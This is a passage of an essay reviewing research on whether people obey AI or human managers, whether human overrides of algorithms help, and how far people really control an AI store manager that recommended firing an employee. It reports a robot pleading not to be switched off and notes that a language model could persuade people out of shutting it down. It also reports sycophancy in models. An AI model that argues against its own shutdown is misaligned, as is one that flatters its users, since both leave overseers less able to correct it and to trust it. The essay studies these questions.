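Lanz and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. Participants may have assumed that a human supervisor knew Jamie personally and had a reason that the message left out. On this account, they obeyed the human more because they guessed that he had more information, not because they had more respect for his rank. The gap might shrink if they knew that the AI had read years of Jamie's appraisals.

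The experiment with 491 people also suggests that firms can't assume employees who obey their bosses will obey an AI as readily. People who said they generally follow their supervisors without dissent showed a larger gap between their obedience to the human and to the AI, as did older and more experienced participants.

Some reluctance to obey a machine could be useful, but the reluctance found so far is too weak to serve as a safeguard. A clerk might refuse to record a 16-hour shift as two shorter ones if the order came from the scheduling system, but do it for the manager. In three of the experiments, however, the difference between obedience to the AI and to a person was less than a third of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between people, and participants still moved about a quarter of the way towards what the AI ordered. Lanz and colleagues hesitate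 to recommend replacing human supervisors to prevent misconduct. An AI can also send the same bad instruction to every branch at once, so it could do more harm than one bad manager even if each employee were somewhat less likely to comply.

### A manager robot and a bot that removed edits

How many people obey a machine also depends on what it tells them to do. Wright, Dang and Sebo (2025), in *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off*, asked 50 visitors to a research centre in Chicago to build towers from cardboard blocks. A small manager robot called Alex directed the work, and a partner robot called Kit brought the blocks. Kit made planned mistakes. Alex told participants to fetch the right block themselves when Kit brought the wrong one, to move Kit when it got stuck against a wall, and to switch Kit off when it began driving in circles.

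Alex got 56% of participants to fetch the block, but only 16% to move Kit and 30% to switch it off. When Kit was stuck, 15 people helped it try again and eight moved it. Of the 15 who later switched Kit off, five apologised to it.

The researchers had introduced the robots to half the participants as a team that had trained together, and to the other half as strangers. Participants carried out 25% of Alex's instructions when the robots were a team and 43% when they were strangers. People seem to notice how a manager and a worker get along, even when both are robots, and to be less willing to undermine a worker the manager appears to like.

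The experiment had no human manager, so it can't show whether people would have obeyed a person more. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether they had to follow Alex's instructions. Wright and colleagues add that people may have been reluctant to handle a robot, which would explain why they obeyed the order to fetch a block so much more often. A loader isn't reluctant to handle lorries, so the result might be more relevant if the dispatch system told him to take over a slow colleague's work.

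Given more time, people may try to change a machine's orders instead of just obeying or refusing them. The University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a historical analysis by Jason Thatcher and colleagues, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. They studied weeks of public debate in 2010 among volunteers about ClueBot, a program that removed vandalism from Wikipedia. ClueBot caught about 70% of the vandalism but sometimes overruled contributors' edits.

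The contributors objected. They couldn't alter the bot themselves, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time.

No participant in the laboratory had this option. Wikipedia's contributors were unusually well placed to use it, because they were unpaid, could leave at any time and belonged to a community that argues about its rules in public. A temporary warehouse worker might have the same complaint about the dispatch system but nobody to take it to. Public debates also record only the people who objected, so they can't show how many others quietly accepted the bot's decisions.

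### Opposite orders from a person and a machine

Experiments that test obedience to a person and to a robot in separate groups can't show what a loader would do if the person said to load one lorry and the robot said to load another. In Manitoba, 86% obeyed the person and 46% obeyed the robot. Suppose that everyone who would obey the robot would also obey the person. Then 40% would obey only the person, 46% would obey either, and 14% would obey neither. If the two gave opposite orders and the 46% all sided with the person, 86% would obey the person and nobody would obey the robot. If they all sided with the robot, 40% would obey the person and 46% would obey the robot.

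A few experiments have set up a real conflict between a person's orders and a machine's. In *He said, she said, it said* (Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović, 2017), an experimenter and a robot gave participants contradictory orders. People typically followed the robot on small matters, such as moving from one chair to another, but not on important ones, such as how to diagnose and talk to patients in a simulation.

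The researchers also varied the experimenter's authority and whether the robot belonged to the participant's group. Neither had much effect on most of what participants did. But when the experimenter had little authority and the robot belonged to the group, participants defied the experimenter's instruction to switch the robot off at the end.

If the main pattern held at work, staff would follow the system on routine matters and the supervisor on serious ones, which is close to what the third view recommends. But they would be judging for themselves what was serious. A loader may think the order of two lorries is trivial when the company could lose its largest customer over it.

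Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, tested 106 students in Hungary. The experimenter told each student to switch off a Nao robot after completing a task with it. As the student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Seventy-one switched it off and 35 did not, though the 35 appear to include some who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do.

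Some of the students had supervised the robot, some had worked with it as an equal, and the rest had only talked to it. Their role made no significant difference to how many left it on, but those who had supervised it refused its request faster and took longer when they gave in.

A third is a large share, given that the human gave an explicit instruction and the robot only made a request. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* covers an earlier German experiment in which 43 students heard a similar plea after the experimenter had said only that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Thirteen of them (30%) left it on. The two experiments differed in other ways, but comparing them gives no sign that a direct order from a person made students more likely to press the button.

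These results have more to do with whether people will stop an AI than with which lorry they would load, because pitying a frightened robot is different from obeying it, and a dispatch system has no reason to say it is afraid of the dark. They should worry anyone who thinks humans must always be able to switch an AI off. That ability is of little use if a single sentence can stop a third of people from using it, and a current language model could write a far more persuasive one.

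One study suggests that people will follow a machine over a person if the machine has been given the job of deciding. Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, put participants in a team with a human and a robot. McClurg (2025), reviewing research on compliance in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, reports that whichever of the two held authority had significantly more influence on participants. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to divide authority between people and machines in advance.

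University of Toronto Engineering describes a less encouraging result. In an experiment with 32 volunteers, a robot tried to change people's answers on memory and attention tasks, and it persuaded them more often when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. Both findings may be right, because this robot was not competing with a human and was disputing people's answers rather than directing their work. A crew might obey a dispatch system with formal authority rather than the shift manager, and still be annoyed by it.

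In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram describes an experiment in which two human authorities gave conflicting orders. Partway through, one experimenter told the participant to go on giving shocks and the other said to stop. Of 20 participants, 18 stopped immediately, and nobody went on to the end. Most of them probably wanted to stop anyway. Opposite orders may let people obey whichever one they prefer. If so, a crew given conflicting orders about which lorry to load would load the easier one, and would still have followed an order.

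No experiment seems to have given employees opposite orders from their own supervisor and from an AI that managed them. The closest experiments used students, toy-like robots and tasks that took no more than an hour.

### From the laboratory to the loading bay

Participants in Manitoba could leave without losing anything. A loader who disobeys could lose shifts or his job, which might make him more obedient to the manager, the system or both. His choice in a conflict may depend mostly on which of them can punish him. If the system automatically counts an unfinished task against him, but the manager will forget the argument by tomorrow, he has good reason to load A even if he respects her far more. Lanz and colleagues told participants that the supervisor controlled their promotions, but the participants were earning about a dollar for an online survey and had no career at the firm to protect.

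The experiments were also too short for anyone to form habits. None of the Hungarian students had dealt with a humanoid robot before, and some of their hesitation may have been surprise. A crew might follow the screen without thinking after six months of good loading plans, or ignore it after a few bad ones. Either habit could outweigh people's first reactions to a machine.

Results with older robots may not fully apply to present AI. Derek Cormier, who programmed the robot in Manitoba, told CTV News that "it's just a stupid machine". A current AI system can explain why lorry A should go first and answer the crew's objections. But the Manitoba robot was less limited than it looked, because a person in the next room secretly controlled it and could reply to what participants said. Its replies were slower and less varied than the actor's, but it could hold an argument. Better conversation alone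 might therefore not make people obey a machine as readily as they obey a person.

People might obey a machine because it knows more than they do. The experiments didn't involve that kind of authority, since renaming files takes no expertise and the robots had no special insight into whether participants should continue. The robots only insisted, and participants went on. People may respond differently to a dispatch system that has often been right about traffic and unloading slots. The obedience experiments barely test this, so they are a poor guide to whether a crew would agree that the more reliable party should prevail.

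A warehouse could test which orders crews obey by giving them conflicting instructions from the shift manager and the dispatch system during training shifts, when a late lorry does no harm. It could give only half the crews a written rule about whose orders take priority, and vary whether the manager or the system approves each crew's hours. The researchers would record which lorry each crew loaded, how long it hesitated and whether anyone made a phone call, then repeat the test with the same crews three months later.

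## Whether managers make better decisions when they overrule an AI

Suppose a shift manager overruled a dispatch system 50 times last year, and the company wants to know whether deliveries went better as a result. The company has records of how deliveries went under the manager's decisions, but it can't know how they would have gone under the system's plans. Even if 45 of the 50 deliveries arrived on time, the system's plans might have done as well or better.

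In most management decisions, nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. An employer finds out how its new recruits perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points out that when a committee screens ideas for new products, its failures are "by construction, invisible", because an idea that it wrongly rejects never reaches the market.

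Any study of overrides therefore needs a substitute for the missing outcome, and its results are only as reliable as that substitute. The best evidence from real workplaces concerns tools much simpler than current AI, such as questionnaire scores. This evidence is still useful because the decisions had real consequences, which is rarely true in experiments with language models.

### Hiring, car parts and bail

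*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. Once the test was in place, 445 managers hired 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had overruled the test only when they learned something useful at interview, their workers should have been better. Early departures are expensive for these firms, where the median worker stayed 99 days and spent several weeks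 of that in paid training.

The test was informative but far from perfect. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. In the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

This proxy for the missing outcome has two weaknesses. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down appears to have overruled the test. Managers may also make exceptions when the green applicants are unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems, but the managers they compared had chosen for themselves how often to make exceptions.

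*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested the effect of letting merchants at a car-parts retailer overrule a data-driven stocking tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. The overrides did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. Once the part has sold for years, the sales record contains most of what the merchant knows.

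*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, who decide whether defendants go home to await trial. An algorithm gives the judge a risk score and recommends release or detention. The judge's legal task is to release most defendants while minimising misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime). Nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released.

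The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so they all see a similar mix of defendants. Lenient judges' cases therefore show how often the kind of people whom strict judges detain misbehave when released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict judge releases 80 of 100 defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and 10% of the 80 misbehave. A more lenient judge releases 90 out of a similar 100, and 12% misbehave. If the trend continues, a judge who released all 100 would see 14% misbehave, or 14 people. Only 8 of the people the strict judge released misbehaved, so about 6 of the 20 she detained would have done so if released.

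Angelova and colleagues repeated this kind of estimate for many cut-offs in the risk score, which let them compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a judge who was merely more lenient would have looked less accurate.

Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides of an algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new violent crimes.

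The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, for defendants who looked similar on paper, and they had similar years of experience. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, one of the few visible differences between the groups. In a survey about setting money bail, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm had no data on. The less accurate judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

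### Overrides that Zalando blocked

The most direct way to measure the effect of overrides is to block some of them at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the online fashion retailer Zalando did this. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can override it with a larger discount. Their overrides applied to about 7% of daily prices but 15% of revenue.

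An experiment at Zalando covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. Whenever a manager overrode the algorithm's price, a formula compared the profit margins expected at the two prices. For a random group of products, Zalando blocked the overrides that looked bad on this measure, and profits rose.

The other experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries, and this time Zalando blocked all overrides in the treatment group. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. The ban stopped bad overrides, but it also stopped the ones that the formula rated well, which had been raising profits.

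Both sides of this result make sense. The managers followed fashion closely and could notice a trend before it appeared in the sales data. But they also set the same discount for a product in every country. Although this was simpler than pricing each market separately, it ignored differences in demand that the algorithm could use.

### When the AI gives its reasons

Unlike a risk score, a language model can write a paragraph defending its recommendation. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research which found that such explanations make people worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. It quotes the researchers' claim that explanations "suppress productive overrides", which are cases where a person correctly recognises that the AI is wrong and rejects its advice.

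*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social entrepreneurs. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners decided which of 48 entries in a global health competition should go on to the next round. Some decisions were made without AI help. For others, the screeners saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, either alone or with written reasons.

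Okoone, a technology consultancy, reports that screeners' decisions matched the AI's about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 54% when they didn't. Since the two would have agreed 54% of the time anyway, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 21 percentage points.

When the AI failed an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed its decision 12 percentage points more often if it gave written reasons. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. Experts were as susceptible to the reasons as the other screeners.

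The researchers compared the screeners' decisions with the verdicts of four human experts. The experts assessed every entry, including those the screeners rejected, so the researchers could check every decision. But a mistake here means disagreeing with the panel, and nobody knows which entries would have improved anyone's health.

By that standard, the AI's recommendations helped. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. The 2026 version, which Wright quotes, found instead that the recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Screeners who saw reasons rejected more entries that the panel wanted to keep. The researchers concluded that the written reasons discouraged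 useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Lane and colleagues tracked screeners' mouse clicks and found that those who looked more closely at the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry were more likely to override it, especially when it had explained itself. Screeners can look up a factual claim about an entry. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes earlier research in which people tended to engage with an explanation if checking it was easier than doing the task themselves. If a dispatch system explains that "the ring road is closed until midnight", a manager can check that in a minute, whereas she would have to take three fluent paragraphs about network efficiency on trust.

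Other recent experiments had less dramatic results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and that fewer people beat the AI. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) covers an experiment in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors after reading its explanation, compared with 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. However, in the researchers' August 2026 revision of their paper, the differences between the kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance. In a small study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations but accepted about as much advice as they did without them.

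*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a modest benefit from explanations, which raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

If an AI with those acceptance rates is right 90 times in 100, the explanations would lead people to accept about four more correct answers and catch only 0.2 fewer mistakes. Even an explanation that only makes people more compliant can therefore improve results if the AI is accurate. Such an explanation does harm when the AI is often wrong, or when its rare mistakes are far more harmful than its usual successes are helpful.

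People may also follow an AI without realising there was anything to override. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At several points the evidence supported two defensible choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists agreed with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

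Neither option was wrong in these cases, so nobody made an error by agreeing. But the agent's randomly assigned preference determined most of the analysis, and a company reading the specialists' reports would have been unlikely to notice.

### Telling chess players what to do, or only alerting them

Chess largely removes the measurement problem because a strong chess program can score both the move a player made and the moves she rejected. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that used this scoring to compare two ways for an AI to help. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, the AI showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

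Players did best at the critical moment when the AI showed them the move, but they then took longer and made more mistakes on the moves that followed. One said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." An alert alone improved the immediate move less, but it made players stop and think, and their later moves were also stronger. For expert players, an alert provided over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. Weaker players benefited less from alerts and often needed to be shown the move.

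The experiment suggests that following good advice can leave people less prepared for the next decision, when they might need to overrule a bad recommendation, though it didn't test whether players were right to reject the AI's moves. The shift manager could similarly lose track of the loading bay by following good advice. A dispatch system might therefore give her a finished plan on ordinary nights, but on difficult ones tell her only that the loading order matters more than usual. That would make sense only if she has time to think and knows the work well.

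Another chess experiment, *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, looked directly at players who rejected good advice. They ignored too much of it, and weaker players lost more than stronger ones by sticking to their first idea.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The clearest difference between people who improve on an algorithm and people who don't is useful private information. The better judges had relevant information about defendants that the algorithm lacked, and the car-parts merchants did best where there was little sales data. But extra information isn't enough, because the less accurate judges had it too. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each judge's decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the models of their own decisions, so their extra information was helping. The less accurate judges did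 worse than their models, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

*Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports that MIT researchers found people can treat an AI's answer as an independent second opinion even when it rests on evidence they have already seen. Combining the two judgements can then make decisions worse. A manager who has read the same traffic report that the dispatch system used has little reason to overrule it unless she can name information she has that the system lacks.

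Feedback probably matters too, though none of these studies tested it directly. A judge may learn that someone she released committed a crime, but she never learns that someone she detained would have committed none. This may explain why the better judges were no more experienced than the rest. The less accurate judges also overreacted when a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence. They became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

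Without feedback, a manager can also lose confidence in overrides that were right. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people, who tended to be less confident when advice they believed came from an AI contradicted their judgement. The drop was larger among people who rejected the advice. Telling them later whether they had been right would at least let them learn whether their doubt was justified.

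Incentives can make people either more or less willing to overrule an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less and did better, though they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The experiment shows that incentives can make people more sceptical of AI advice, but it doesn't measure the advice's usual effect, because the questions were chosen to make the AI fail.

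Fear of blame can also have the opposite effect and lead managers to follow an AI. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not others. A recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the judges expected less blame for mistakes when they could point to the algorithm. A shift manager who could likewise point to the dispatch system would follow it even when she had good reason not to.

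Paying for results can also discourage people from looking for reasons to object. In an experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted defaults. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Whether the overrides were good decisions depends on whether the lender cares only about profit. Scoring them by repayment would count every one that lost money as a mistake.

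Checking an AI's answer takes longer than agreeing with it. One way to make people spend that time is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that interfaces that make people think first can reduce overreliance. But in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and many still deferred to it. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, 73.3% of those without AI experience switched to the wrong answer after seeing a written explanation.

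### Whether the older results flatter managers

The judges did worse than a risk score, and the recruiters did worse than a questionnaire that rated applicants in three colours. Current AI is much more capable than either tool, and as shown earlier, a more accurate system is right in a larger share of disagreements unless the manager has information the system lacks.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people given AI advice without explanations rejected about 30% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to reject. At those rates, if the AI were right 90 times in 100, they would make 27 bad overrides and 4 good ones. If it were right 98 times in 100, they would make about 29 bad overrides and fewer than one good one. People would presumably reject less advice from such a reliable system, but unless they also became better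 at recognising its mistakes, most of their remaining overrides would still be wrong.

Managers may also have less private information than they used to. A hiring test did not include what was said in an interview, but a language model can read the transcript and the references. It could also read a bail defendant's medical and financial records, if the court allowed it, and so use some of the information that helped the better judges decide well. A dispatch system connected to the phone system might identify the anxious customer before the manager does.

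The older results probably overstate how well managers do when they overrule an AI that now sees everything they see. They remain a better guide where a manager has information the AI lacks, such as something a driver mentioned in the yard. There is little direct evidence, because the field studies of hiring, stocking, bail and pricing used older algorithms and the MIT Solve experiment used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Nobody has yet published a study like the one on bail for managers who overrule a current AI.

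### Restricting overrides or improving them

Companies could take this evidence as a reason to restrict overrides. Most judges made worse decisions when they overruled the algorithm, recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, and better AI will tend to widen the gap between AI and human performance. But the evidence could also support keeping overrides and improving them, because 10% of judges beat the algorithm and a complete ban cost Zalando revenue.

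People who override well are hard to identify, which makes it difficult to adopt the obvious compromise of letting only them override. The better judges looked much like the others on paper. If a shift manager is right in 60% of her disagreements with the dispatch system, it would take about 100 disagreements to distinguish her with reasonable confidence from someone who is right half the time. In the earlier example, the manager and the system disagreed on 26 nights in every 100, so collecting 100 disagreements would take more than a year, and the vendor might have replaced the software by then.

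Restricting overrides by the kind of case is more practical. The car-parts retailer could let merchants overrule the tool on new products and make overrides harder on old ones. Zalando goes further by estimating what each override will cost and blocking the worst. This worked, but the estimates rely on the same company forecasts as the prices people want to override. If the forecast is wrong about a new fashion, the formula may block the override that would have corrected it. A safer version would ask the manager for a reason instead of blocking her, and let her go ahead if she gives information the forecast lacks.

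Companies could also collect the missing evidence. On nights when little depends on the loading order, a company could settle each disagreement between the manager and the system by tossing a coin, then compare the results. A single warehouse would collect data slowly, but a company with 20 warehouses would have about five disagreements a night, or roughly 300 in two months. That would show whether overrides help on average, and in which kinds of case, before the next software update made the results obsolete.

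These findings don't justify taking away a manager's power to stop the system. The field studies measured overrides of algorithms that were working normally. They can't show how much an override helps when the map wrongly shows a bridge as open, because such errors are rare and may not have occurred during the studies. A company could reasonably require the shift manager to give a reason before she sends lorry B ahead of lorry A, but let her halt both without giving one.

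## Whether supervisors really control an AI that manages people

A supervisor's authority to overrule an AI gives her little control if she can't use it. The Conversation describes how a man named Diallo lost his job because a previous manager hadn't renewed his contract in a new computer system. Other automated systems then processed his departure. The software was far too simple to count as AI, but his managers could not explain what had happened and were "powerless to overrule the system".

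Diallo's managers had nominal control, since they were in charge of him on paper. A supervisor has effective control if she can find out about a decision in time, has enough information to judge it, and can reverse it. This differs slightly from Aghion and Tirole's real authority, which belongs to whoever actually makes the decision. A shift manager who approves the dispatch system's plans on trust has given up real authority over them, but she still has effective control if she would notice a bad plan and could stop it.

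This kind of control is harder to keep when the AI manages people. De Stefano (2025) argues that companies are building managerial power into automated processes that are difficult to scrutinise or contest, and that managers as well as workers can lose power as a result. A small shop in San Francisco is an unusually well-documented case.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Labs is an AI safety company with about ten staff. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company put AI agents in charge of seven vending machines. The company also signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

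Luna runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude, but reports disagree about the version. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8, as does TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising The Decoder's report. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 seems more likely because The Star's article quotes Andon Labs' post about the case.

Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, sometimes after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. In one week, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules without needing anyone's agreement first. It referred problems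 it couldn't solve, such as a broken checkout tool, to "the Board".

The shop's staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and then adding "For now."

Luna also wrote the employee handbook. Its attendance policy set a formal written warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. Luna then lost track of the handbook. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the rest pass. The employee had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

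Eventually a member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy and proposed a warning. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* calls it a formal warning, while TechFeed calls it a verbal one. The staff pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

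People at Andon Labs reviewed and accepted the recommendation. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person gave it (Pirate Wires, 2026). Andon Labs published its account on 14 August, the same day Perrigo (2026) broke the story in TIME with *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

Andon Labs wrote that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. Whether it was depends on what counts as an AI boss. Tangermann's *Amazon Used An AI to Automatically Fire Low-Productivity Workers* describes documents showing that Amazon had used a computer system to track and dismiss hundreds of warehouse workers who missed their quotas, though the system did not make every decision. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TIME's report, makes the narrower claim that this was the first such decision by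 a large language model.

### Who decided

One reading is that Luna did its job as a manager by firing the employee, and Andon Labs only reminded it of its own rules, which it had forgotten. This reading has some support, since Luna chose dismissal over a milder option. The Next Web also reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the lab would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical, and that he didn't think this one was. That suggests the reviewers were checking whether the dismissal was acceptable, and might have approved it even if they would have chosen differently.

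The other reading is that Luna agreed with its supervisors. They raised the subject, and people don't usually ask whether an employee they hope to keep is "really the right fit". When Luna proposed a warning, they gave it a reason to go further. They then approved the result and carried it out.

The staff's second intervention is hard to interpret. It supplied a missing fact, that the person had already been warned, and another warning makes little sense in that case. But it also hinted that Luna's first answer seemed too mild, and a language model might respond to that hint as much as to the fact.

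Who gave the earlier warnings also matters, and the accounts conflict. The Next Web and Ynetnews report that Luna issued escalating warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, says Luna let all 17 late shifts pass without a warning. If Luna gave the warnings and forgot them, the staff were reminding it of what it had done, but if people at Andon Labs gave them, people were already doing much of the managing.

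On any of these accounts, the employee would probably have kept the job longer if nobody had prompted Luna, and would certainly have kept it if the reviewers had refused. Nobody knows what the staff would have done if Luna had insisted on a warning, but they knew about the lateness and the earlier meetings, and for a time they knew more than Luna did. People therefore seem to have kept most of the real authority over the dismissal, although Luna had real authority over the greeting cards.

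The dismissal is a poor test of control because the supervisors and the AI ended up agreeing. The search for a replacement, which TechFeed also describes, is a better test because Andon Labs blocked a hire that Luna wanted. There were several concerns about the applicant, and Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees, but it still arranged a paid trial shift and then recommended hiring. Andon Labs required at least one referee to respond before anyone was hired. None did, and the applicant didn't get the job.

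### The same case with seven models

Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. More capable models tended to do so more consistently, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs gave no explanation. After someone on social media predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, the company tested that model too and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

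Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time will do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A model that recommends it half the time will not recommend it in any of the three runs one time in eight. So the replays can distinguish models that nearly always recommend dismissal from those that hardly ever do, but can't support much finer distinctions.

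The differences between models are some evidence against the reading that Luna simply agreed with its supervisors. If Andon Labs' presentation of the case had been enough to produce Luna's answer, GPT-5.6 Terra should have given the same one. GPT-4o's results are harder to explain. According to TechFeed, critics had called this model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its users. Such a model might be expected to infer that Andon Labs' staff wanted a dismissal and to recommend one, but GPT-4o seldom did. Perhaps its sycophancy extended to the employee, or perhaps the staff's questions were less leading than they look in hindsight.

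Andon Labs could use different replays to test whether the model exercises its own judgement or follows hints in the prompt. One replay could keep the employee's record the same and change the prompt, for instance to ask what support the employee needs. Another could keep the prompt and change the record, so that the employee had been late only twice. A model that exercises its own judgement should recommend dismissal only in the first case, and a model that follows hints should recommend it only in the second.

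The models agreed more about hiring. In all 21 replays of the decision on the replacement, they recommended hiring the applicant and treated the frequent job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them how the dismissed employee had behaved, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. But once the referees proved unreachable, they recommended hiring anyway in 17 of the 21. Because the models shared this weakness, asking a second one for its opinion would have done little to protect the shop from a bad hire.

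These results also raise a problem of control beyond any single decision. An owner who upgrades the model behind an AI manager may get a stricter or more lenient boss without changing the handbook. The Star quotes Petersson's warning that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Luna's leniency depended on the model and the state of its memory in the summer of 2026, and the employees had no assurance that it would last.

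### Orders that the staff had to correct

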